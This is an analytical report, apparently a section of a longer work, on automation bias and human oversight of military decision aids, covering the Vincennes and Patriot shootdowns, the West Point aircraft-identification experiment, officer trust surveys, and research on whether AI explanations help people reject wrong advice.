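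These explanations call for different remedies. Practice under stress might reduce scenario fulfilment, and stricter wording of spoken reports might stop people confusing range with altitude. If Aegis had switched the numbers, a calm crew could have made the same mistake unless it knew that the system did this, and an automatic alert would have been a better remedy than a training course.

The display made any of these errors harder to catch. The large screens the captain watched could not show current altitude, which appeared only on smaller readouts. Those readouts did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive numbers in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an Aegis engineer who had served on warships in the Vietnam War, had argued unsuccessfully for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s.

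The Navy had rated the Vincennes's training highly. The ship missed two exercises for the region because it deployed at short notice, but it made up some of the practice in the Philippines, where the crew had to pick out attackers among ordinary air traffic in one exercise. Ding cites government auditors who found that crews in Aegis sea tests could work out roughly when a threat would come, where it would come from and what type it would be. Such tests reward crews for recognising an attack quickly but give them little practice in recognising that there isn't one. Fogarty recommended that some target drones in live exercises fly like airliners, close to simulated attackers. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci also announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

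### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it recommends targets and a person authorises each shot. In automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it, so a crew that does nothing has in effect accepted the recommendation.

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules allowed the battery to fire in self-defence. According to the British inquiry, which Ding quotes, the crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could confuse aircraft with these missiles, but developers had not corrected the fault and the Army had not included it in operator training.

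Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery without causing casualties. Commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired again. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Around the start of April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

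The Tornado case is a commission error, since the crew acted on a wrong classification. The F/A-18 case is less clearly one, because the director did not mean to accept any recommendation and either did not know or did not remember what the order would do in that mode. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew it had fired at an aircraft. Practice in spotting wrong classifications could help with the first kind of mistake, but preventing the second requires knowing what the system will do next.

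Base rates matter here too. Suppose that 10,000 friendly flights and 10 enemy missiles pass a battery, which detects every missile but mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. The battery will report 20 missiles, 10 of which are friendly aircraft. A crew that knows only that the system is right about 99.9% of friendly flights may not realise that half its missile warnings are false. The real figures are unknown, but by Hawley's count two of Patriot's 11 missile engagements in the war hit friendly aircraft.

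### What the Army had taught its crews

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In 2004 a general asked the laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team found that the Army had trusted the automation naively and had not prepared crews to oversee it.

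When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. That guidance changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles and the Army became very confident in it. The Army then reduced the training and experience level of its crews. Hawley had warned about this in a 1992 working paper. After the 2003 shootdowns, a senior specialist on the Army's investigation told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

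The Army's board of inquiry criticised training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Instructors certified crews for carrying out procedures correctly, so a crew could qualify without having to question a classification. Hawley argues that such training makes operators brittle in the same way as software, because both handle familiar cases well and unusual ones badly.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed Patriot's performance. According to Ding and to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, its findings covered much more than training. The panel faulted the operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software. The equipment for telling friend from foe had also performed poorly, as it had in earlier exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The panel recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

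### Patriot and Aegis compared

Like Patriot, Aegis can identify targets and fire without a person's approval. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita therefore compare the two systems as similar technologies used by organisations with different habits.

| | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default | The Navy preferred decisions by people |
| Use of automation | In automatic mode, few points at which operators could influence an engagement | Separate automatic functions, which crews could switch on singly or together |
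| Crews | Inexperienced, and moved on before becoming proficient | Several qualified officers and sailors helped identify each aircraft |
| Training | Rote drills and trust in the system | Warnings that equipment could fail |

The table makes the Navy look slightly better than it should. The warning comes from a 1991 manual, so it does not show what the Vincennes crew had learned by 1988. Under the same manual, crews who were short of time and could not get the correct friend-or-foe reply were to assume that the contact was an enemy, so doubting the equipment could make them more likely to fire. The Vincennes's senior air-warfare officer had served aboard for five years, but another officer in a key air-defence post had not completed the qualification for it.

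Preferring human decisions affects how often people override a machine, but not necessarily how well they judge when to override it. The comparison cannot show which service's approach was safer, because it rests on a handful of accidents and the systems were used for different tasks. Ballistic missiles can arrive too quickly for people to handle each step, so Hawley still supports a high level of automation against large missile attacks.

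### Which lessons apply to learned models

Neither system used machine learning. Engineers had written the rules and, with enough time, could trace how a system produced an output. Crews could not do this in a minute or two, so both systems were opaque to them in practice.

Much of what went wrong could happen with any software, whether or not it learned from data. People can pass on a machine's output incorrectly, treat repeated reports as independent evidence, or misunderstand which mode a system is in. Any software also becomes riskier when used outside the conditions it was built for. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, but Patriot worked in much more crowded skies, where mistakes in identification were more likely.

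Teaching crews about particular faults may be harder with learned models. Engineers can often describe a fault in rule-based software precisely enough to warn crews about it. In 1991 a timing error in Patriot's software grew the longer the computer ran, and the system failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. A learned model may fail on some combination of image, angle and weather that nobody can state as a rule, and its mistakes may change when developers retrain it. A list of its known faults would be less complete and go out of date sooner.

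Checking the underlying measurement may not work with learned models either. On the Vincennes, a glance at the right readout would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. If a model labels a blurred shape as a launcher, there may be no equally simple number to check.

### Would more training have been enough?

Ding thinks the larger cause was how the Pentagon bought software. Contractors worked from requirements set at the start, and operators could give feedback only near the end, when changes were difficult and expensive. Jaffe recalled that the Navy discussed Aegis's software requirements with the contractor in a single meeting that lasted a few hours. Ding doubts that even experienced Patriot crews could have done much better with so little time and information. Ding chose these cases to test a theory about software development, and accepts that several causes overlapped.

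Training could have helped more in the Vincennes case. The officer who passed on the wrong altitude had access to the correct one and could have checked it in a moment. But staffing made that check less likely. Captain Rogers had moved the best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him, where the officer also had to handle radio reports, and a less experienced officer took over the post where the error might have been caught. Showing altitude on the large screen would have helped even a crew that forgot to check.

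The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had less evidence to work with, because the friend-or-foe equipment that should have exposed the mistake was unreliable. Training can teach a crew to doubt a classification, but without other evidence the crew must still choose between the risk of shooting down a friendly aircraft and the risk of letting a missile hit its own radar. For Patriot, design and staffing therefore look like larger causes than training, although training that included the known fault would have given the crew a reason to hesitate.

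After 2003 the Army began training crews on incidents like the shootdowns and teaching them to query the system's classifications. It did not lengthen training substantially, and it still moved people out of these jobs before they became proficient. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley had also come to think it unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a system reliably, because they cannot stay alert for hours while nothing happens. But Hawley gives no error rates from before and after the changes, so the new training may have reduced mistakes without eliminating them.

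## Does military education help? The West Point aircraft-identification experiment

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin counted errors in an experiment at the US Military Academy at West Point, which educates future Army officers. Hawley's account of the Patriot crews has no such count, but the experiment used a much simpler task. The researchers asked 236 cadets to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, gave them advice that was often wrong, and compared them with civilians of about the same age. The cadets followed wrong advice from an AI less than half as often as the civilians did, but it is much less clear that their education was the reason.

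### The task

The cadets took the survey in May 2025. All were taking a compulsory international relations course, so they came from many fields of study. The course director emailed 529 cadets, offering a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 completed the survey, typically in about 12 minutes.

Participants learned to tell the two sides' aircraft apart by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and immediate feedback. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify the aircraft in each of ten test pictures, where part of the aircraft was covered. In the first five, participants could still see enough to work out the answer. In the last five, one of the three features was missing altogether, so nobody could be certain.

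After each first answer, a "team member" usually offered an identification. The survey described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained for these conditions or still being tested. Participants then saw their first answer again and could change it. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

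Four of the eight kinds of advice were right and four were wrong, and the survey chose among them at random. The advice, even from the "extensively tested" adviser, was therefore right about half the time, no better than a coin toss between two possible answers. Participants had no way of knowing this. Someone who ignored every recommendation would have lost no accuracy on average, so a group could do well in this experiment by rarely changing its answers. With an adviser that was right 90% of the time, the same habit would have hurt the group's accuracy.

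The civilians came from an earlier run of the experiment, which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. In 2022 they surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. For the comparison with West Point, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin selected the 702 respondents aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

### How often cadets followed wrong advice

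Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin had reasons to expect either result. Officers might rely on a machine because they feel pressure to decide quickly, but military schooling might also make them more careful. The percentages below use different denominators.

| | Counted over | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice | All easier rounds with AI advice (516 and 1,592) | 3.9% (20 rounds) | 9.0% (143 rounds) |
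| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted | Easier rounds with wrong AI advice (870 for both groups together) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" right AI advice | All easier rounds with AI advice (516 and 1,592) | 44.4% (229 rounds) | 45.1% (718 rounds) |
| Changed answer after advice | All rounds with advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |

The first row includes rounds in which the AI was right, so nobody could have made this error in them. The second row excludes those rounds and adjusts for differences such as age, sex and practice score, so its figures are about twice as high. It is the better guide to what happens when the AI is wrong. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the civilians.

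After wrong advice, cadets abandoned fewer right answers than civilians did, even though they probably had more to abandon, since cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right and civilians got 52%. The gap therefore isn't explained by cadets having fewer chances to go wrong. But the cadets' figure comes from only 20 errors.

These counts exclude the harder rounds because participants could not check the advice in them. This makes mistakes easier to define but removes the rounds that most resemble opaque advice. A cadet who rejected a wrong identification in the easier rounds did much like what the air-warfare officer on the Vincennes could have done by glancing at the altitude readout. The experiment is less informative about people like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, who had little reliable evidence to check against.

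The cadets also changed their answer more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference (6.5% against 6.1%). Among the civilians, neither the testing nor the type of adviser had a statistically significant effect. The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, about twice the rates in its text, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the exact rates.

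Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin see the cadets' response to testing as a sign that they match their confidence to a system's quality. This was a sensible way to use the information they had, but it could not have made their answers more accurate in this experiment, because the "well-tested" adviser was wrong just as often. Officers who rely on a test record depend on whoever ran the tests and reported the results.

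### Whether cadets rejected right advice

The third row of the table appears to show that cadets were as reluctant as civilians to accept good advice, but the count behind it seems to include many rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin conclude from this result that whatever protected cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept right advice. If so, courses would need to address accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice separately.

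The paper describes the count as covering rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the totals do not fit that description. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four-ninths of them, there should be about 524 easier rounds with AI advice, which is close to the paper's count of 516. Advice chosen at random contradicts a first answer about half the time, so there should be only about 260 contradictions. The civilian total is also about twice as large as it should be.

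The AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds. The paper counts 229 of these, or 89%, as rejections. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as they had been in practice, the cadet was already right and the AI agreed in about 199 of the 258 rounds, and the AI offered a correction in only 59. In at least 170 of the 229 "rejections", the cadet would therefore have kept a right answer that the AI had just confirmed.

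The same calculation for the civilians gives at least 336 of 718. The two rates are probably close because the AI was right in about half the rounds for both groups, and most people in each group kept their first answer.

The published counts are not enough to determine how often cadets rejected right advice after a wrong first answer. Subtraction suggests that they accepted about 29 such corrections, but the figure would be 39 if chance had produced 268 rounds with right advice instead of 258. The same problem affects the paper's finding that rejecting right advice was much more common than following wrong advice. Both conclusions may still be true. To test them, researchers would need a separate count of the rounds in which the AI was right and the participant's first answer was wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a study of ways to reduce misplaced reliance, measures reliance only where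 the person and the AI initially disagree.

Even with the right denominator, keeping an answer would not prove distrust of the machine. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin acknowledge that a participant may have felt sure of the first answer. Whether soldiers reject good advice remains an important question, because experiments found strong algorithm aversion among Israeli military personnel, according to an abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

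### Did West Point's teaching cause the difference?

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presented the experiment as evidence that training works. The research paper is more cautious in places. It says that cadets' training appears to make appropriate use of AI more likely, but that the study cannot prove this. The study did not randomly assign young people to West Point or a civilian university, or test cadets before and after a course.

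West Point teaches all cadets basic skills for working with AI, and its theme for 2024–25 was "The Human and the Machine". The cadets scored almost twice as high as the civilians on knowledge of AI. But West Point also selects its students. The cadets were more likely to be men (72% against 43%) and to have studied science or engineering (59% against 36%). They all attended one American academy, whereas the civilians came from nine countries, and the published analysis does not adjust for country.

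The adjusted results give little support to the idea that knowledge of AI protected the cadets. The analysis included each participant's background in AI, beliefs about AI, practice score, age and sex. None of these clearly predicted who would follow wrong advice, but being at West Point still did. If lessons about AI had helped, we might expect people with more background in AI to have made fewer of these errors, whichever group they belonged to. The analysis tested only for a steady rise or fall in errors, so it may have missed a benefit that didn't follow that pattern. The difference between the groups may also reflect admission standards, discipline, interest in military aircraft or anything else that sets cadets apart.

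Skill at recognising aircraft may be a large part of the explanation. The civilians' practice score of 52% is barely better than guessing. People who know they are guessing have good reason to defer to an adviser described as extensively tested, so some of the civilians' errors may have come from reasonable decisions. In Horowitz and Kahn's full sample, people who got every practice picture right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

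Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin adjusted for practice scores, but five pictures measure skill only roughly, so part of the West Point effect could still reflect the cadets' greater skill. If it does, a course in recognising aircraft might protect officers from wrong identifications at least as well as a course about AI.

The surveys also took place three years apart, and ChatGPT was released between them. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin argue that this matters little because recognising a wing shape does not depend on knowing about technology. That is true of the first answer, but people may well have reacted differently to an "AI algorithm" after seeing chatbots make mistakes. The paper attributes some of the cadets' higher AI scores to the later date.

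The experiment did not measure omission errors, because participants had already been shown a picture and asked about it, and they could not revise their answer when no advice came. They also answered before seeing any advice. Officers who see the machine's answer first might accept wrong advice more often than the cadets did.

Nor did the study include experienced officers. Studies in other professions suggest that experience can help with one fault without curing it, or make the other worse:

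- *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten cases, which built up trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.
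- *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on a task in education. With three of the four kinds of AI advice tested, the tutors were more likely to answer wrongly when the AI was right.

Neither result transfers directly to a military staff, but both are reasons to test serving officers before assuming they would do as well as the cadets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin recommend such studies. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita warned in 2024 that automation bias can cause even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors. Horowitz told Defense One that the results suggest training could be effective, but that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

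A stronger test would randomly assign cadets to a course on evaluating AI or a different course of the same length, then give both groups the aircraft task. The advice should be right more than half the time, so that cadets who reject all of it score poorly.

### A little knowledge of AI

Many armed forces are likely to begin with a short introduction to AI rather than a four-year education. Horowitz and Kahn's survey gives some reason to worry about this. They expected people who know nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who know a little to overestimate their understanding and rely too much on AI, and people who know a lot to be more discriminating. This is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with shallow knowledge of a subject are overconfident.

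The researchers scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, combining answers to quiz questions, familiarity with the subject, and experience of programming and using AI products. The estimated probability that someone would change their answer after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the scale, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. The rise was largest for familiarity alone, which includes having heard about AI in the news or from friends. There, the probability rose from 19% to 29%, then fell to 22%.

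The curve is less certain at high scores because three-quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31. Nobody scored above about 0.9, so the 16% figure is an extrapolation. The published coefficients imply about 19% at the highest scores anyone achieved.

The location of the peak also affects how to interpret the West Point results. In the raw data, people changed their answers most often at scores around 0.2, but after adjustment for country, education and other differences, the coefficients imply a peak at about 0.42. The cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly different version of the scale. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin place them further along the curve towards good calibration, but on the adjusted curve they would be close to the peak.

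Changing an answer is also not necessarily overreliance, because the new answer may be right. Horowitz and Kahn separately compared changes from wrong to right with changes from right to wrong. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of these changes that went from wrong to right rose from about 50% to almost 70% as background in AI increased. This is better evidence that knowledge helps people use advice well, but it leaves out everyone who kept their first answer, including those who rejected advice that would have corrected a mistake.

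Participants with above-average trust in AI in general were much more likely to follow the algorithm if it had been tested, while testing made little difference to those with below-average trust. Showing a test record to a sceptical class may therefore change few decisions.

None of this shows how a course would change a person, because the survey compared different people at one time, and those who know a lot about AI differ in other ways from those who know little. A short course might move a novice into the range where people defer too readily, or it might avoid this by concentrating on how systems fail. Instructors could find out by testing how students respond to right and wrong advice before and after the course, since a quiz about AI would show only whether they had learned the facts.

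### What senior officers say they trust

The best evidence on more senior officers concerns their attitudes. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were aged 36 to 55, and future generals and admirals will come from this group. In an earlier article for the Modern War Institute, Lushenko describes a convenience sample of nearly 100 officers, so it does not represent the armed forces as a whole.

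Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, in which people rate descriptions whose features vary at random, to estimate how much each feature matters. The officers imagined a large war against a powerful enemy in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology. Each officer rated nine versions of it, from strong distrust to strong trust. The versions differed in nine features, such as the technology's purpose, precision and likely civilian casualties. The table shows the main effects, with the ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

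| Change in the description | Effect on stated trust |
|---|---|
| Highest instead of lowest number of civilian casualties | −0.31 |
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a person | −0.09 |
| Collecting intelligence instead of carrying out strikes | +0.07 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 |

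Civilian casualties changed ratings by about one and a quarter points on the original five-point scale, nearly three times the effect of precision. Neither where the technology operated (on the ground, in the air or in space) nor which other countries had adopted it made a clear difference. As a check, Lushenko showed officers the same description at the start and end, and 87% of the repeated ratings matched.

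The officers evidently cared about what a system would do as well as how accurate it was. One officer wrote that a strike system with no accountable human should have precision above 95%. Regulation also raised trust, though it doesn't necessarily make a system more accurate. So "trust" in this survey seems to have included approval of how the military would use the system, although Lushenko defines it as an expectation of reliable performance.

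The scenarios are quite different from the decisions this kind of training would prepare officers for. Lushenko's 2026 article treats the answers as evidence about strategic decision-making, while the Modern War Institute article treats them as evidence about working with AI on the battlefield. The officers rated a technology as a whole. They received no recommendations from it, so they had no chance to accept right ones or reject wrong ones. Some of the randomly combined scenarios were also strange, such as one in which a communications relay caused civilian deaths. Lushenko notes that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

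Stated trust can differ from behaviour for practical reasons. An officer may distrust a system but still use it because a superior has ordered it or there is no time to do anything else. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers can approve technologies they do not trust. An officer who trusts a system in general may also reject its advice because a patrol has just reported something different.

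In the West Point experiment, people with similar trust in AI behaved very differently. Cadets and civilians had almost the same overall trust, 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the civilians were more than twice as likely to follow wrong advice. Such averages can hide differences in the answers to individual questions. Civilians who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points. The cadets were also both more excited about AI and more worried about its dangers.

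In November 2023 Lushenko gave the conjoint survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares students at civilian universities to become officers. The cadets reported more trust than the war-college officers and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially when those systems contributed most to the mission. That could mean they would accept more wrong advice, or only that they would tolerate errors for the sake of the mission. To find out which, researchers would have to give both groups recommendations already known to be right or wrong and record which ones they accepted.

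## Showing the reasons: the Israeli targeting replica and the Australian cadet simulation

The war-college officers rated AI technologies without receiving advice from any of them. In *Black Box Warfare*, Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky (2026) came closer to the real task by replicating an AI system used in military targeting and asking Israeli military personnel whether to approve strikes. Participants approved fewer strikes when the intelligence came from the AI than from human officers, but more detailed information closed the gap. In an Australian experiment, AI labels on video of possible attackers had no detectable effect on trainee officers' decisions to shoot.

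### The Israeli targeting replica

The abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, reproduced on Schneier on Security, reports two experiments with 2,015 participants in total. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project as an experimental survey in which people assess intelligence from either AI or human analysts about a target. Some scenarios involved much more collateral damage than others. A reader who summarised the paper in the comments on Schneier on Security says the strike scenarios in the second experiment came with three items of source data.

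The researchers tested whether people would defer to AI because it seemed objective. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, complains that legal scholars often assume they would, without evidence. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from a human officer than when it came from AI, especially when collateral damage was high, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky calls this a single study with clear limitations.

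Approvals depended on more than the advice. The same reader reports that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. Technological literacy was related to how confident people were in their decisions, which is not a measure of whether those decisions were right.

### What an approval rate leaves out

These results show how willing people were to act on AI advice. They would show skill at judging that advice only if some recommendations were right and others wrong, and participants approved the right ones more often. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary reports approvals of right and wrong recommendations separately.

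The larger gap at high collateral damage could come from sound reasoning. Suppose participants believe that human analysts are right about 90% of targets and the AI about 80%. If a strike would endanger few civilians, they might require 70% certainty and approve recommendations from both. If it would endanger many, they might require 85% and approve only the analysts' recommendations. Treating the two differently is algorithm aversion if the AI is as accurate as the analysts, but reasonable if the AI is less accurate.

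A preference for human advice also doesn't rule out automation bias, because people can rely too much on both sources. If only 60 of every 100 recommendations from each source are right, participants who approve 90 from human analysts and 80 from the AI still approve at least 20 wrong strikes on the AI's advice.

The effect of the extra information is ambiguous for the same reason. If it adds ten approvals per 100 recommendations, those could be sound strikes that participants would otherwise have refused, or strikes on the wrong people. According to the abstract, the explanations promoted "more thoughtful evaluations", but careful thought helps only if it leads people to reject more of the bad recommendations. And if everyone in the second experiment saw the source data, the evidence for the data's effect comes from comparing two experiments, which may have differed in other ways.

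Even after a target is correctly identified, someone must still decide whether to strike, because, as Shereshevsky points out, the law of armed conflict permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. A participant might believe that the AI had found the right person and still refuse to strike because too many civilians were nearby. An experiment on reliance would therefore need separate questions about whether the target is correct and whether to strike it.

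It could do this by varying the source of the advice, its correctness and the amount of supporting data independently. Some of the wrong recommendations should contain a flaw that the data reveal, such as a photograph taken before the target moved. Others should have no visible flaw, to test whether a fuller display makes people more confident even when it gives them nothing useful.

Differences between surveys and real operations may explain why the findings seem hard to reconcile with reports that personnel in Gaza approved AI-suggested targets in as little as 20 seconds. Survey participants don't have a queue of targets or a superior waiting for an answer. They also know where the advice came from, and a commander can't be more cautious about a machine-produced target without knowing that a machine produced it. A former senior Israeli officer told the press that intelligence reports often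 did not make clear whether the data came from people or from AI, according to Ynetnews.

Reluctance to accept AI advice would not necessarily mean fewer strikes either. Shereshevsky imagines a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. If commanders approved 80% of the human-led process's targets and only 60% of the AI's, they would approve 80 strikes a year from the former and 10,950 from the latter.

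### Labels on a gunner's screen

Participants in the Australian experiment could watch the possible target for themselves. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Most were in their third year, and almost half had taken a university course in military ethics.

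Each trainee played a gunner who controlled a remote weapon and protected colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each, moved a crosshair with a mouse, and either clicked to shoot or let the clip end. The rules allowed fire only after "positive identification" of hostile intent. Trainees learned in the briefing that armed civilians lived in the area, so carrying a weapon did not by itself make someone an enemy.

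In one series of clips, a person came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera, in military or civilian clothes. In the other, a man or woman walked past a colleague with a gun or a phone. Some clips had no labels. Others had correct or incorrect labels, made up of boxes and words that imitated object-recognition software. Dobos and colleagues could therefore count right and wrong decisions under each condition.

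The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether they were correct or not. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees relied on what they saw for themselves. That would make sense if they could see what the person was holding, but the published coefficients imply that they were often wrong. The table converts those coefficients into percentages, assuming a standard logistic model and averaging over the other conditions on the log-odds scale.

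| What the person held | Right decisions, clearer video | Right decisions, less clear video |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle (first series) | 93% | 82% |
| Camera (first series) | 29% | 14% |
| Gun (second series) | 96% | 98% |
| Phone (second series) | 94% | 87% |

Holding fire was the right decision in the camera clips, so the trainees must have shot most of the people carrying cameras, and correct labels could have helped a lot. The second series left much less room for improvement, though wrong labels could still have caused mistakes. In the clearer video, the coefficients imply that trainees made the right decision about 94% of the time with incorrect labels and 97% with correct ones, a difference that chance could easily explain.

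### How large an effect the Australian experiment could have missed

An experiment's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. The 81 trainees made 972 decisions. If the three label conditions were equally common, each had about 160 decisions in each series, and the analysis split these again by video quality. Twelve decisions by one person also contain less information than 12 decisions by different people, because someone who shoots readily in one clip will probably do so in others.

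In the clearer camera clips, trainees were right about 29% of the time on average across the three label conditions. Based on the published standard error, the 95% confidence interval for clips with correct labels is roughly 22% to 38%. The experiment detected no effect from the labels, but a correct label might still have prevented nearly one wrongful shooting in ten, or done some harm.

No label result reached statistical significance. The closest was in the less clear video of the first series, where trainees did worst without labels. Oddly, the coefficients imply that they did best with incorrect labels. This may be chance, or the box may have drawn attention to the object in the person's hands regardless of the word beside it.

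The trainees also had reasons to ignore the labels. Dobos and colleagues had warned them that the labels could be wrong, and think this warning may have led some trainees to ignore every label. If correct and incorrect labels were equally common, ignoring them all would have done no harm on average, as with the advice in the West Point experiment. A warning without an error rate does not help trainees judge whether ignoring the labels would do harm.

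The gunner had to decide whether the person intended to attack, and even a correct label such as "rifle" would only have identified the object the person was holding. A label would have been most useful in the camera clips, where recognising the object should have been enough to hold fire.

### What different explanations let an officer check

The gunner could compare a label with the video underneath it, but someone who receives a finished target recommendation may have nothing to compare it with. Designers can add several kinds of explanation, each of which lets the user check different things. The example in the table is a truck that a system has labelled a missile launcher.

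| Explanation | What the officer sees | What the officer can check | What may remain hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | The photograph, the time it was taken and a report of a radio signal | Whether the evidence is recent and whether separate sources agree | Evidence that the display leaves out |
| Highlighted features | Colour over the parts of the photograph that most affected the label | Whether the system used the truck or a shadow beside it | Why those features led to that label |
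| Confidence | An 80% probability that the truck is a launcher | Which labels most need a second look, if past probabilities matched results | Whether conditions have changed since the tests |
| Written account | A paragraph of reasons | Whether the stated facts are true and support the conclusion | Whether those reasons produced the label |

Source data differ from the rest because they let officers judge the case directly. An officer who can see that the photograph shows a fuel tanker doesn't need to know how the model works. *Show me the evidence* (2026), which compares evidence with written explanations in fact-checking, similarly distinguishes encouraging people to consider evidence for themselves from helping them understand the system's reliability.

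However, the system may select which data to show. Suppose ten reports concern the truck, and seven of them suggest that it belongs to a farm. A display of only the three reports that best support the "launcher" label would look convincing and contain nothing false. Commenting on the Israeli experiment, another reader on Schneier on Security asked how an analyst could know whether the AI had withheld something. Officers could ask for the strongest evidence both for and against a recommendation, but only if the display allows it.

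Highlighting can expose a crude mistake, such as a label based on the road instead of the truck. It is less useful when the system has used the right part of the picture but mislabeled it, as Wood's example of the husky and the flute showed. Confidence figures can mislead if the enemy has changed its vehicles or camouflage since the tests.

### Whether explanations increase acceptance of wrong advice

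In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only an AI's predictions had some ability to judge them, relying more on accurate predictions than on inaccurate ones. For other participants, who also saw explanations of varying persuasiveness written by a large language model, reliance on inaccurate predictions increased as much as reliance on accurate ones, and in some cases more. The explanations did not meaningfully improve people's average accuracy or how well their confidence matched their results. Persuasive explanations also made response times longer and more variable, which would matter to an officer with only a minute to decide.

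The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues gave a more favourable result. Written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, without measurably reducing how often people overrode wrong advice. Mishra and colleagues caution that the result does not show that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

Whether such a change is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose 80 of 100 target recommendations are right, and an explanation raises acceptance of both right and wrong ones by ten percentage points. Officers then strike eight more correct targets and two more wrong ones, so they make six more correct decisions overall. But if a wrong strike is five times as bad as a missed target, the two extra wrong strikes do as much harm as ten missed targets, while the explanation prevents only eight, so it does more harm than good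 even though it improves accuracy.

Some explanations help people catch errors. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on a language model's answers, while sources helped users reject incorrect ones. *AI Knows Best?* cites an experiment in which explanations of cause and effect helped people recognise when an AI was unreliable. It also notes that people are more likely to question a decision when its visual and written explanations conflict. For example, an officer might notice that the text refers to a launch tube while the highlighted area shows an empty road.

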